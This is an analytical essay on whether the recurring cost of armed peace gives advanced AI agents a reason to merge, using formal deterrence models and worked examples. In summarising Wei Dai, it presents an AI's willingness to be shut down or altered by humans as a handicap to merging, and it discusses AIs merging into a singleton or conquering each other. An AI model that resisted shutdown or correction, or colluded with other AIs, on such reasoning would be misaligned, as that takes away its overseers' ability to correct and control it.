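# The cost of armed peace as a reason for advanced agents to merge

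## What armed peace costs and why merging might save it

Armed peace is a lasting state without war in which each side keeps up forces or defences because of the other. The sides may be states, companies or artificial agents, where "agent" means anything that has goals and controls resources. Suppose two agents will never fight, because each is strong enough to make attacking it unwise. Each still spends resources every year on the forces that deter the other, on infrastructure hardened against attack, and on guards, sensors and reserves that duplicate the other's. Neither wants any of these things for their own sake. If the two became one agent, they would no longer need to guard against each other and could use those resources elsewhere. Merging might therefore be worth something even to agents that would never have gone to war.

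Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memorandum that shows how such spending comes about. The question was whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would "have spent a good deal of money and be no better off". Its author recommended building and, Jervis notes, never raised the possibility that neither side would build.

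### The terms of the problem

An agent's burden is the share of its resources that it spends on arms and defences in peacetime. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) formally model this with two states in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Each state has one unit of resources per period and spends part of it on arms, which only improve its chances in a war. In peace, a state with a burden of 0.05 lives on the other 0.95, plus its half of whatever the two states dispute. It keeps spending the 0.05 each period for as long as the rival exists.

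Agents spend on defense because they live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them can enforce their agreements. Jervis argues that even governments content with the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to stay content, so each has to prepare for the possibility that the other will change its mind. They aim for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making its expected result worse for the attacker than peace. Some defenses alarm only attackers, as in Jervis's example of a householder who puts bars on the windows. Others also threaten people who have no plans to attack. Britain's navy kept the shipping lanes open, but it could also raid the coast and cut the trade of other countries. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. It tends to increase the burden of defense, since each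 side's purchases give the other a reason to buy more.

Arms also help a state to get its way in disputes that never lead to fighting. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) includes this use in a model of two states and finds a feedback loop in deterrence. When a state spends more on arms, peace becomes worth less to it. It then has less to lose by attacking, so its rival needs more arms to deter it.

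The cost of deterrence depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how far technology and geography favour an attacker over a defender with given forces. Jervis asks two separate questions about this balance. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Siege cannon shifted the balance towards attack, while oceans and mountain ranges favour defence.

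Merging means replacing two or more agents with one that pursues an agreed compromise of their goals and holds all their resources. In an alliance, the members keep their own forces, and after a conquest only the winner's goals count. The idea that unity saves on arms is very old. After conquering the rival Chinese kingdoms in 221 BC, Qin Shi Huang left an inscription on a sacred mountain promising that people would never need to take up arms again. Bressler and colleagues, who tell the story, rank voluntary federation above Qin's method because it removes the costs of anarchy without a war. They add that federation often fails because the parties cannot credibly commit to sharing power afterwards and because of national feeling.

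### The claim for artificial agents

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), makes a very general argument for unity. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine would all count. Each can solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among these problems. He worries mainly about the destruction they could cause, but adds in one sentence that they "are costly even when they do not emanate in war". He does not estimate the cost.

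Wei Dai made a more detailed argument in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list. Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when people who act for an organisation follow their own interests.

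Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging is much easier for them. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions (a utility function scores every outcome by how good it is), then transfer all their information and assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests to police. The original two would need to check only once, during construction, that it will pursue the agreed average, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Trading partners, by contrast, incur transaction costs indefinitely. Dai tentatively concluded that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton.

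The message also covers minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could adopt one combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai saw that this process might stop at two blocs, since no third party would be left to verify a further change.

Dai's list of the costs of staying separate does not include arms, but the argument also applies to them. Separate agents spend resources every year on deterring each other, and a merged agent would no longer need to deter its former rival. Adding arms to the list matters because an agent can't avoid being a target as easily as it can refuse to trade.

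Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The post's premise is that AIs will probably coordinate at lower cost and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. Dai argues that AIs able to merge would have no reason to keep the peace among themselves by law. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would do so, and that the same law would protect human property. Dai also argues that an AI unable to merge would be at a competitive disadvantage, so methods of making AI safe have to preserve its ability to merge. For example, an AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not. Dai leaves open how much merging would save.

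### Why the saving is hidden

The usual argument for merging is that it would prevent wars. LessWrong's *Value handshakes* reproduces a version by the essayist Scott Alexander, in which an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets another that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks total defeat, a victory that leaves it weak enough for a third party to destroy, or a scorched-earth weapon devised by the loser. They would also have to divert resources to a military build-up, which Alexander counts among the losses of war. But if both agree that the first AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can merge into a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

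Alexander also compares the merger with a treaty that gives half the universe to each side. He judges the merger better because every resource can go to the use it suits best, and because the two present a united front to outsiders. He does not list avoiding the cost of guarding the border between the two halves as a reason.

Work on how many superintelligent AIs the future will contain has a similar gap. The basic model in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* includes only lengths of time, so it leaves out the resources needed to maintain a defence once it is ready. The model compares the time a leading AI needs to prepare an attack with the time a second AI needs to prepare a defence, plus the time by which the second AI lags behind the first. If the attack is ready first, one AI remains. Otherwise, more than one survives.

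On this way of counting, strong defences seem to remove the reason to merge, because no attack can succeed and so there is no war to avoid. Jervis similarly argues that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger and more secure unit. Yet the defences themselves use resources for as long as the peace lasts. The total would be greatest in a more or less stable equilibrium with no one in overall charge, a future that *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an avowedly speculative essay, contrasts with control by a single AI.

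Theorists of war have studied this expense more directly, as a possible cause of war. A state may prefer to fight once rather than pay for deterrence forever, an idea Kant set out in 1795. "War is inefficient, but so is a costly peace," as Bressler and colleagues put it. In their model, the winner of a war never has to arm again, so a short, decisive war can leave states better off on average than a long peace under heavy arms. Agents that could end this expense by merging, without a war, would have even more reason to do so.

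### The comparison, and three replies

Merging is worthwhile if the recurring saving, added up over the years the agents care about, exceeds the one-off cost of merging plus any new recurring costs over those years. The saving includes only what each agent spends because of the other. Suppose two agents have 100 units a year each and spend 6 of them on defence, 4 against each other and 2 against everyone else. Merging frees 8 units a year, or 4% of their joint resources, plus whatever they save by sharing guards against outsiders. If the merged agent needs 3 units a year to keep its own parts in order, 5 of the 8 remain each year to offset the one-off cost.

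Some doubt that merging would save much, because strong defence already makes armed peace cheap. Jervis holds that when defence has enough of an advantage and states are roughly equal in size, aggression becomes next to impossible and anarchy "relatively unimportant". An agent can then answer each increase in its rival's forces with a smaller increase of its own, so the competition settles down. If defence is much stronger than attack, each side can tolerate forces far larger than its own. The United States, protected by distance, spent fairly little on its security for most of its history. Bressler and colleagues agree that strong defence is the best case, in which anarchy remains but costs little. They also describe a condition under which attacking is never worthwhile, however much technology favours it, because even the winner would lose more than it gained. They suggest that nuclear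 weapons may already have put much of the world in that position, and they see no case in their results for uniting the whole planet under one government.

Others accept that armed peace is expensive but deny that agents must merge to end the expense. Separate agents can adopt arms limits, which are formal or tacit agreements to spend less on arms. Jervis observes that in a game the players expect to repeat indefinitely, each would give up the power to cheat if the others were similarly restrained. *Arms Races and Cooperation* examines unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation as ways for rival states to reach such limits, with examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. Bluffing, poor intelligence and misread signals all make limits harder to reach. Fearon's model also allows for such cooperation, but only within the war constraint, which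 requires arms to stay high enough that neither side prefers a sudden build-up and attack to peace. On this view, a merger should get credit only for ending the spending that would remain under the best available limits. Bostrom's definition of a singleton even allows for one without a merger, in which agents keep their separate goals but all follow one self-enforcing moral code.

The remaining reply is that a merged agent has running costs too. For companies, these are the agency costs in Dai's comparison. Bostrom expects some kinds of singleton to spend heavily on extra layers of bureaucracy, and says that whether the gains from coordination would cover this depends on the singleton's structure and technology and on how severe the coordination problems are. Merging could also cause losses that don't appear in a budget. A badly run state may fall behind its rivals, lose people to them or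 learn from them, but a bad singleton would have no rivals to correct it. Bressler and colleagues leave such losses out of their model but acknowledge that some historians attribute part of the cultural achievement of the Greek and Italian city-states to their rivalry.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai's sequel to the 2019 post, addresses the point about bureaucracy. It argues that coordination costs among people rise faster than the number of people, which is why companies stop growing at some size. A company whose workers were all AIs aligned with its chief executive would avoid nearly all of these costs, because they come from differences in values. That would make a merged agent cheap to run, but it would still lack the outside rivals whose absence worries Bostrom.

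## Models of arming to deter an attack

### Arming out of uncertainty

Agents may arm because they do not know what their rivals want. The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article, *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He argued that groups with no authority above them have to worry about attack, whether or not people are aggressive by nature, because they cannot be certain of their neighbours' intentions.

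Jervis describes the problem with two games. In Rousseau's Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. For states, mutual disarmament is the equivalent of the stag, and each state prefers it to every other outcome. A state may still arm because it fears that another will misunderstand the situation, give in to temptation or distrust a third party. Voicing this suspicion gives the others more reason to arm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each state would most like to be armed while its rival is not. If they play only once, arming is the rational choice even against a rival that is certain to disarm.

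Whether merging is necessary depends on which game the agents are in. In a Stag Hunt, each agent prefers to cooperate if the other will, so two agents who could verify this by inspecting each other's goals could disarm and stay separate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, inspection would only confirm their suspicions, because each agent prefers to defect whatever the other does.

How much an uncertain state spends on arms also depends on how badly a mistake would hurt it. Jervis argues that a state able to survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement can wait to see what others do. It doesn't need to match their arms in peacetime, because it can mobilise just before a war or even after one starts. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show its intentions before acting, but Austria could not, because it had strong neighbours on all sides. Jervis concludes that anarchy would affect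 a world of small states much more than a world of large ones. If so, a merged agent might save on defences against outsiders as well as on the defences its parts had kept up against each other.

### Arming without uncertainty

Even with perfect information, agents would keep spending on arms if they had something to gain by attacking. Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and things they value for their own sake, and decide in each period whether to attack. Powell finds conditions under which neither state ever attacks, and shows that one pair of peaceful outcomes is better for both states than any other, though they keep buying arms even in those outcomes.

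This peace lasts because the states take turns setting their arms. Each knows that its rival can respond before it can adjust again, so it arms enough to make an attack unattractive, and the result is a permanent stalemate. Neither state is mistaken about the other's aims. Powell also suggests that anarchy has little significance unique to international politics, which makes it easier to apply the reasoning to agents other than states.

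*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) explains why earlier models of arms races could not produce this result. In Lewis Richardson's 1919 equations, each state's arms rose automatically in response to the other's, so the states made no choices. Cold War theorists often used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which states chose whether to arm but could not use the weapons. These models therefore could not show how many weapons deterrence requires.

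### Deriving the war constraint

Fearon's 2018 model, outlined in the introduction, can be used to answer that question. It has two states, assumed here to be identical, each with resources of 1 per period. They choose their arms at the same time, observe each other's choices and then decide whether to attack. A state that spends a on arms has 1 − a left to consume. If peace holds, the states also divide a set of disputed issues worth γ per period, such as fishing grounds or the terms of trade.

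A war ends the contest permanently, and the loser gets nothing afterwards. The winner keeps its own resources, takes all the disputed issues and gains the rival's territory, worth μ per period. It never has to arm again, but it pays a war cost of c in every later period. Bressler and colleagues, who use the same payoffs, explain that the cost recurs because a one-off cost would become irrelevant to very patient states.

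The next ingredient is a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's arms into its chance of winning or its share of a prize. Suppose an attacker with arms x faces a defender with arms a. A common formula gives the attacker a chance of

mx / (mx + a),

where m is the offensive advantage. If m is 1, equal forces have equal chances. If m is 0.1, the attacker needs ten times the defender's arms for an even chance.

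Suppose both states hold arms of a, and one considers a breakout, which means arming fast and attacking before the other can respond. It puts everything it has into arms for one period, so x = 1, giving up that period's consumption, and then attacks. Its discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. When this factor is close to 1, one lost period matters little compared with all the periods that follow.

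Staying at peace is worth 1 − a + γ/2 per period, since equal states split the issues equally. A breakout succeeds with probability m/(m + a) and is then worth 1 + γ + μ − c per period. Peace is therefore safe only if

1 − a + γ/2 ≥ [m / (m + a)] × (1 + γ + μ − c).

This is the war constraint in mathematical form. The states can't agree to arm less than it requires, however much both would like to, because each would then do better by attacking.

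### How large the lowest safe burden is

The simplest case has no disputed issues, so γ = 0 and arms serve only to deter. Multiplying both sides by m + a and collecting terms turns the constraint into a quadratic equation:

a² − (1 − m)a + m(μ − c) = 0.

Its smaller solution is the lowest safe burden. The net prize, μ − c, is the value of conquest minus the cost of war.

With m = 0.1 and a net prize of 0.2, the lowest safe burden is 2.3%. A state that broke out against this burden would win about 81% of the time, but to become 20% better off it would have to accept a nearly one-in-five chance of losing everything it has. Deterrence only requires that defeat be likely enough to outweigh the prize.

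| Offensive advantage (m) | Net prize (μ − c) | Burden needed if arms were costless to hold | Lowest safe burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 15.0% | no peaceful level |

Doubling either the offensive advantage or the net prize roughly doubles the burden, and doubling both multiplies it by about five. In the last row the equation has no real solution, so no level of arms deters an attack. If μ equals c, no arms are needed, because even certain victory would leave the attacker no better off.

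The gap between the last two columns comes from the feedback that Fearon identified. In the first row, spending 2.0% on arms would be enough to deter a rival whose peacetime income was 1. But the rival is also spending 2.0% on arms, so peace is worth only 0.98 to it and it has slightly less to lose. Deterring it now takes 2.24%. The rival needs to spend the same, which lowers its income again, and the required level settles at 2.28%. In the last row, the required level never settles. It rises from 15% to 23%, 28% and 33%, and at the tenth step it exceeds everything the states have.

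Bressler and colleagues prove more generally that states at peace become steadily worse off as the offensive advantage grows, because deterrence takes more of their resources. They also prove that a large enough shift, from extreme defensive to extreme offensive advantage, changes the only outcome from peace to war. The saving from a merger therefore grows as m rises, until armed peace breaks down and the alternative to merging becomes war.

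Too much arming can also lead to war. In the first row, a burden above about 88% would violate the war constraint, because the states would have so little left to live on that a gamble on conquest would look better than peace. With both parameters doubled, the safe range narrows to between about 12% and 68%. No burden is safe when 4m(μ − c) exceeds (1 − m)². Just before that point, the lowest safe burden is (1 − m)/2, or 35% of all resources if m is 0.3.

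In this model, patience makes a breakout more tempting, because the attacker gives up consumption now and enjoys the conquest later. Theories of repeated games usually emphasize the opposite effect, that patience helps cooperation because patient players care more about keeping a good relationship. Suppose μ is 0.5 and c is 0.3, so that the net prize is again 0.2. The lowest safe burden is 1.4% with a discount factor of 0.95, compared with 2.3% for states that weigh the future almost as heavily as the present. Very patient agents would therefore spend more each year on armed peace, and they would also weigh that spending over many more years when deciding whether to merge.

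### Arms that also win disputes

Deterrence explains only part of what states spend on arms if arms also help them bargain. Suppose the disputed issues are worth γ = 0.4 per period and each state's share is proportional to its arms. A state with arms a₁ facing a rival with a₂ then receives 0.4 × a₁/(a₁ + a₂). The other assumptions are unchanged, with m = 0.1 and a net prize of 0.2.

When both states hold arms of a, a state that spends slightly more gains γ/(4a) per extra unit. This exceeds the unit spent as long as a is below γ/4. Unrestrained rivals therefore arm up to that point, each spending 10% of its resources. They still split the issues equally, as they would at any equal level of arms, so neither gains from its spending on bargaining.

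With these numbers, the war constraint becomes a² − 1.1a + 0.04 = 0, and its smaller solution, about 3.8%, is the lowest level to which the states could cut their arms. Arms limits could save the other 6.2 points if each side could check what the other was doing, but only a merger could remove the last 3.8. Each state's income would be 1.10 per period without restraint, 1.16 under the best limits and 1.20 after a merger, before counting the merger's own costs.

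The 3.8% floor expresses Fearon's limit on cooperation as a number. Fearon also argues that the factors that set the constraint, such as the offensive advantage and the value of territory, determine how much military effort anarchy requires, and compares these predictions with data on the size of states' forces. In the example, comparing a merged agent with two unrestrained rivals would overstate the gain from merging by more than half, because most of it was available without merging.

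How much arms limits could save, and how much only merging could save, depends heavily on how much is in dispute. If the disputed issues were worth 10% of a state's resources (γ = 0.1), unrestrained bargaining would lead each state to spend only 2.5% on arms, but it would need 2.7% to be safe. The war constraint would then set the level of arms, and limits could not lower it. Below about 11%, arms limits save nothing and merging saves all the arms spending. Above that, limits become steadily more useful because the states have more spending to cancel.

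Large disputes also raise the lowest safe burden, since the winner of a war settles every issue in its own favour. Even if μ equals c, so that the rival's territory is worth only what the war costs, states with 0.4 in dispute need an arms burden of about 1.8%. Agents with no other reason to conquer each other may still have to guard against conquest if it would settle their disputes.

### When peace costs more than war

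Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) calls for the gradual abolition of standing armies, because their constant readiness for war threatens other states and leads them all to compete without limit in the number of soldiers. Peace eventually becomes more oppressive than a short war, so states attack to end the burden. Kant makes an exception for citizens who train periodically to defend their country.

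The modern version starts from the puzzle of why two sides would fight when war destroys resources and both should prefer to agree on its likely result. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, objects that this reasoning ignores the costs of peace. Sometimes peace leaves both sides worse off on average than war would, which Coe calls "costly peace". The costs can come from arming, sanctions or the extraction of tribute. Coe uses arming to explain the Iraq War, and applies the other two to the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War and to the American War of Independence.

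Fearon's model can produce a peace that is worse for both states than a war with even odds. In one example, γ is 0, the net prize is 0.5 and the offensive advantage is 0.26, a little below the level at which peace becomes impossible. The lowest safe burden is then 28.7%, which leaves each state about 0.71 per period. A war with even odds would give each state a 50% chance of receiving 1.5, or 0.75 on average. Peace survives because neither state can get those odds by acting alone. A state that broke out alone would win only about 48% of the time, because the defender's arms would have the advantage.

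A merger at no cost would give each of them the equivalent of 1, more than either the peace or the war. The argument for merging is strongest in this situation, but the agents also have good reason to fear each other while they negotiate.

War is a poor alternative to armed peace even when the calculation seems to favour it. Bressler and colleagues warn that governments have often overestimated how easily an attack would succeed. They list wars that planners expected to end quickly but that turned into years of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. An estimate of c made before a war is likely to be too low.

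Coe also points out that states have many costly responses to a failure of bargaining, from arms races to proxy conflicts, and choose war only when it is the most cost-effective of them. The absence of war is therefore weak evidence that peace costs little, since two agents may have remained at peace for decades only because war would have been slightly worse.

### Unequal agents

The smaller of two rivals tends to spend a larger share of its resources on arms. An example is the earlier case with m = 0.1 and no disputed issues, changed so that one state has twice the resources of the other while the net prize is 0.2 for both. The large state can put twice as much into a breakout, but it also has twice as much to lose, and the two effects nearly cancel. Each state therefore needs about the same quantity of arms, which takes 2.3% of the small state's resources and 1.1% of the large one's.

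Disputes over issues work the same way. If both states value the issues at 0.4, each has the same reason to arm and spends 0.1 when unrestrained. This is 10% of the small state's resources but only 5% of the large one's.

The result depends partly on what each side stands to win. If the net prize is proportional to the size of the territory, the large state is a more tempting target and has to spend more on deterrence. With net prizes of 0.2 for conquering the small state and 0.4 for conquering the large one, the burden is 2.5% for the small state and 2.2% for the large one. Since the smaller agent usually saves a larger fraction of its resources by merging, it might accept a compromise that gives its goals somewhat less weight than would be proportional to its size.

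In the 2011 draft, Fearon also considers a state that wants only security facing one that wants territory. The peaceful state arms more on average, because it wants to prevent attack or extortion, while the expansionist has no reason to build a large army that it will never be able to use. An observer who judged the two by their spending might well mistake the peaceful state for the aggressor. War is possible, since the expansionist may happen to arm in a period when its rival does not, but Fearon's results suggest that it isn't very likely.

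### Why matched arms may not be stable

In the models so far, states stay at the lowest safe level of arms once they reach it. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, doubt that they would. In their model, two countries choose their arms at the same time, observe the result and then choose between war and peace. If both keep equal forces and war is costly, either could save money by cutting its forces a little without provoking an attack, so equal forces are not stable. Low forces are not stable either, because one country could then gain by arming heavily and attacking.

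In Fearon's model, a state has a strong temptation to quietly cut its arms. If both states hold arms of 2.3% and one quietly halves its own, the other notices only after it has chosen its arms for the period. An attack with those arms would succeed only one time in six, so the state that cut would get away with it for at least one period.

Jackson and Morelli find that, for a wide middle range of war costs, countries must vary their arms unpredictably and war eventually breaks out. In one of their examples, the winner takes half of the loser's future production and each country values the next period half as much as the present one. If war costs each side more than half of a period's resources, the countries can disarm completely. If it costs each side less than an eighth, they can spend three-eighths of their resources on arms and fight at once, partly to avoid future spending on arms. Between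 those limits, there is some risk of war in every period.

In this middle range, countries arm at one of three levels. "Doves" arm lightly and are sometimes attacked. "Hawks" arm heavily and attack doves. "Deterrents" arm at a level in between, too low to make attacking a dove worthwhile but high enough to discourage a hawk. Jackson and Morelli prove that deterrents must exist. If there were only hawks and doves, arming heavily would be the better choice against either, so no country would remain a dove. Deterrents make being a hawk less profitable because they leave fewer countries worth attacking, so it becomes reasonable for some countries to stay lightly armed.

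Powell's states stay at peace because they take turns, with one side's arms fixed while the other responds. Jackson and Morelli think war becomes inevitable if any part of a country's arms can still change while the other side responds. They also assume that countries ignore earlier periods when choosing their arms. Without this assumption, patient states could avoid war by keeping to the lowest safe level of arms, if each expected that a cut would save little and spoil relations for years. Whether armed peace can last therefore depends on how well the agents observe and remember each other's behaviour. Where it cannot last, separate agents lose more than they spend on arms, because they also sometimes fight.

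### Weapons that last

In the models of Powell and of Jackson and Morelli, states buy their arms afresh each period. Fearon compares this to deciding how many soldiers to employ each year. But weapons such as missiles and fortresses last from one year to the next. In the 2011 draft, states can add one unit of arms per period, and units last forever at no further cost. An attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms. The states build until neither could reach that multiple by adding one unit while the other added none.

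If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, one unit each is enough to deter an attack, because adding another would give only a two-to-one advantage. If it needs twice as many, each side builds two units. At a ratio of 1.1, each builds 11. As the ratio approaches 1, the number grows without limit and the arms race becomes permanent. Both sides also need more units if a buildup can go unnoticed for longer, since an attacker could add several before its rival reacted.

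The cost of peace now falls mainly at the beginning. Suppose a unit costs a tenth of one period's resources and the discount factor is 0.95. The discounted average cost over all periods is then 0.5% of each state's resources at a ratio of three to one, and 4.3% at a ratio of 1.1. In a richer version, where the chance of victory rises gradually with more arms, states may decide that the build-up is not worth it and fight at the start. This is more likely if technology favours attack or if they place a high value on territory.

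Durable weapons change the best time to merge. Agents that merge before the build-up avoid all of its cost, while those that merge afterwards can't recover what they have spent on weapons unless the weapons can be put to another use. Real forces fall between the two kinds of model, since they include equipment that lasts for decades but also need crews, repairs and replacements. Only these continuing expenses count as a recurring saving from a merger.

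### Assumptions about information, unity and bargaining

In all of these models, each side can see the other's arms before deciding whether to attack. Deterrence is harder to sustain when arms are hidden, as in a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori that Jackson and Morelli discuss. If some level of arms guaranteed peace, a state could secretly spend nothing on arms and enjoy the same peace, since its rival would not see the difference. Both states would reason this way, so the guarantee would fail. Agents might hide their defences because revealing them would help an attacker, and Fearon's numbers may not apply to them if they do.

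The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker with one set of goals. Jervis notes that a military-industrial complex may value arms for its own sake, and that people who agree about the facts can differ over how much they would pay for a little more safety. States with such internal pressures to arm would spend more than the lowest safe burden. A merger might not end this extra spending, because the groups that wanted the arms would still exist and might find new reasons for them. Most of the calculations above also involve only two agents, so they leave out the risk that a third might attack the weakened winner of a war.

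In Fearon's model, states always divide the disputed issues according to their strength, without fighting or delay. Jackson and Morelli examine what happens when settlement is only sometimes possible. In a version with three levels of arms, a dove can, with some probability, buy off a hawk and sign an agreement that binds both for one period. As this probability rises, war becomes less frequent, but more countries choose to be hawks, because they can collect payments without fighting, and fewer choose to be deterrents. Up to a threshold, the countries' expected welfare stays exactly the same, because what they save on fighting goes into heavier arms.

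## Models of how the burden changes with capability

### Growth on both sides

Agents that become more capable usually become richer too, but wealth alone does not change their burden. If both states in Fearon's model become ten times as productive, each can field ten times the arms. An attacker's chance of winning, mx/(mx + a), stays the same because the factor of ten cancels out. If the value of conquest, the cost of war and any disputed issues also grow tenfold, so do both sides of the war constraint, and the lowest safe burden does not change. With m at 0.1 and a net prize of 0.2, states with 100 units a year need 2.3 units of arms each, and states with 1,000 units need 23.

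The result holds for every contest success function in which only relative effort matters. The best known is the Tullock formula, which gives a side that invests x against a rival's y the share x/(x + y) of the prize. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an article on models of contests, describes the formula as well suited to problems of market competition and cybersecurity investment. Bressler and colleagues set each state's resources to 1, so their results also concern shares of resources and apply to rich and poor states alike.

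Growth can still make merging more attractive if merging takes a fixed amount of resources. Suppose two agents must use 50 units to check that a joint successor will pursue the agreed goals. If they have 100 units a year each, merging saves them 4.6 units a year, and they need eleven years to recover the 50 units. If they have 1,000 units a year each, they need thirteen months. If the resources needed to merge grow as fast as the agents do, growth doesn't shorten the recovery time.

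The burden falls as a share of income if the stakes grow more slowly than resources. Unrestrained rivals who dispute a fishing ground worth 40% of a state's income spend 10% of their incomes on arms. If their incomes double and the fishing ground's value stays the same, they spend 5%.

An agent's satisfaction may also level off as its resources grow. Suppose an agent gets 63% of all the satisfaction it could ever have from its first unit of resources, and 99.3% from five units. With one unit each, and with m and the net prize as before, two such agents need a burden of 1.1%. With five units each, they need only 0.04%, because conquest could add almost nothing to their satisfaction and defeat would remove nearly all of it. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never reach this point. For a similar reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AIs utility functions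 with an upper limit, to reduce what an AI could gain by defeating all its rivals.

The scale result fails in the other direction if victory depends on the difference between the two sides' arms, as it does in some contest formulas. An attacker that commits 100 units against a defender's 10 has a surplus of 90. If both sides become ten times richer and commit the same shares of their resources, the surplus grows to 900 and the attacker's odds improve. The defender would have to spend a larger share of its resources to restore its original odds.

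### Four ways capability could change the burden

Capability therefore affects the burden mainly by changing other conditions. The table starts from two very patient states with no disputed issues and changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Lowest safe burden |
|---|---|
| None (m = 0.1, value of conquest 0.5, cost of war 0.3) | 2.3% |
| Offensive advantage doubles to 0.2 | 5.4% |
| An attacker can arm for three periods before its rival responds | 10.0% |
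| Cost of war rises to 0.4 | 1.1% |
| A victor can use 70% of the loser's resources instead of 50% | 4.7% |

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) lists three ways new technology can shift the offence–defence balance in either direction. Technology may create a new kind of conflict, as computers did with cyberattack. It may change how an existing kind works, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. Or it may simply let both sides invest more, which Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the neglected route.

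The balance may also swing back and forth, since each side works to counter whatever is defeating it. Bressler and colleagues describe how siege cannon made medieval walls vulnerable in the fifteenth century, and Italian architects then designed fortresses that offset the advantage. A burden calculated at one point in such a sequence could be a misleading forecast. Participants in the debate are also more confident about the direction of change than the evidence warrants. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues observe in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most of the literature has assumed, without testing it, that new technologies favour attack.

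The speed of a breakout matters only relative to the speed of the response. If weapons last from one period to the next, an attacker that arms for two periods before its rival reacts has twice the force it would have after one, which affects its odds as much as doubling the offensive advantage. In the example, the lowest safe burden is 2.3% with a head start of one period, 5.4% with two, 10% with three and 20% with four. Beyond about 4.2 periods, no burden is high enough to be safe. If AI made arming, detection and response all ten times faster, the lowest safe burden would stay the same.

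Distance can give a defender time. Bressler and colleagues contrast France, which Germany defeated in 1940 before the French army could learn from its mistakes, with the Soviet Union, which lost vast numbers of troops in 1941 but had enough territory to retreat and adapt. Sabotage can have a similar effect by slowing the attacker. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a forecast that great powers will use cyberattacks or even physical strikes to stop a rival from racing to build a superintelligent AI. A credible threat to do so would make breakouts harder, but the spies and strike forces behind it would be part of the burden.

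More destructive wars lower the burden by making conquest less profitable. For very patient states, deterrence requires no arms once the cost of war exceeds the value of the rival's territory plus half the value of the disputed issues. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models a related effect, in which the attacker's effort damages the territory it wants. If the territory is worth 100 and each unit of force destroys 2, an attacker that needs 20 units to win gets territory worth 60, before paying for the force. The paper suggests that this strengthens the defender's position so much that any additional cost of taking part would discourage an attack.

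Making peace cheap in this way has drawbacks that the burden does not measure. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out accidental nuclear war, harm to other countries, and the dangerous period when a state has nuclear weapons but could not retaliate after a first strike. The low burden also depends on the retaliatory weapons surviving an attack. The policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that submarines are the hardest part of the American arsenal to destroy because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar and most other means of detection. An AI that could find them reliably would make attacking first less risky, and the other side would have to pay for a new deterrent.

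The last factor is how fully a victor can use what it captures. A human conqueror may inherit ruined factories and a hostile population, but a conquering AI could get more use from captured computer hardware if it ran the victor's software as well as it had run the loser's. If the victor can use all of the loser's resources, the lowest safe burden in the example is 8.6%, or 25.9% if the offensive advantage also doubles. These figures follow from the model, but it is a conjecture that artificial agents could use captured resources so fully. If they could, one obstacle to merging would also disappear, because a merged agent could use both sets of hardware for any purpose.

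### Why the worst outcomes lie in the middle

Fearon's analysis stops at the point where peace breaks down. Bressler and colleagues extend it to the wars that follow, to measure states' welfare at every level of offensive advantage. They define welfare as the total present value of both states' future payoffs. While peace lasts, welfare falls as the offensive advantage grows, because burdens rise. It starts to rise again once war is the only outcome and attack is stronger than defence, so the graph of welfare against offensive advantage is U-shaped.

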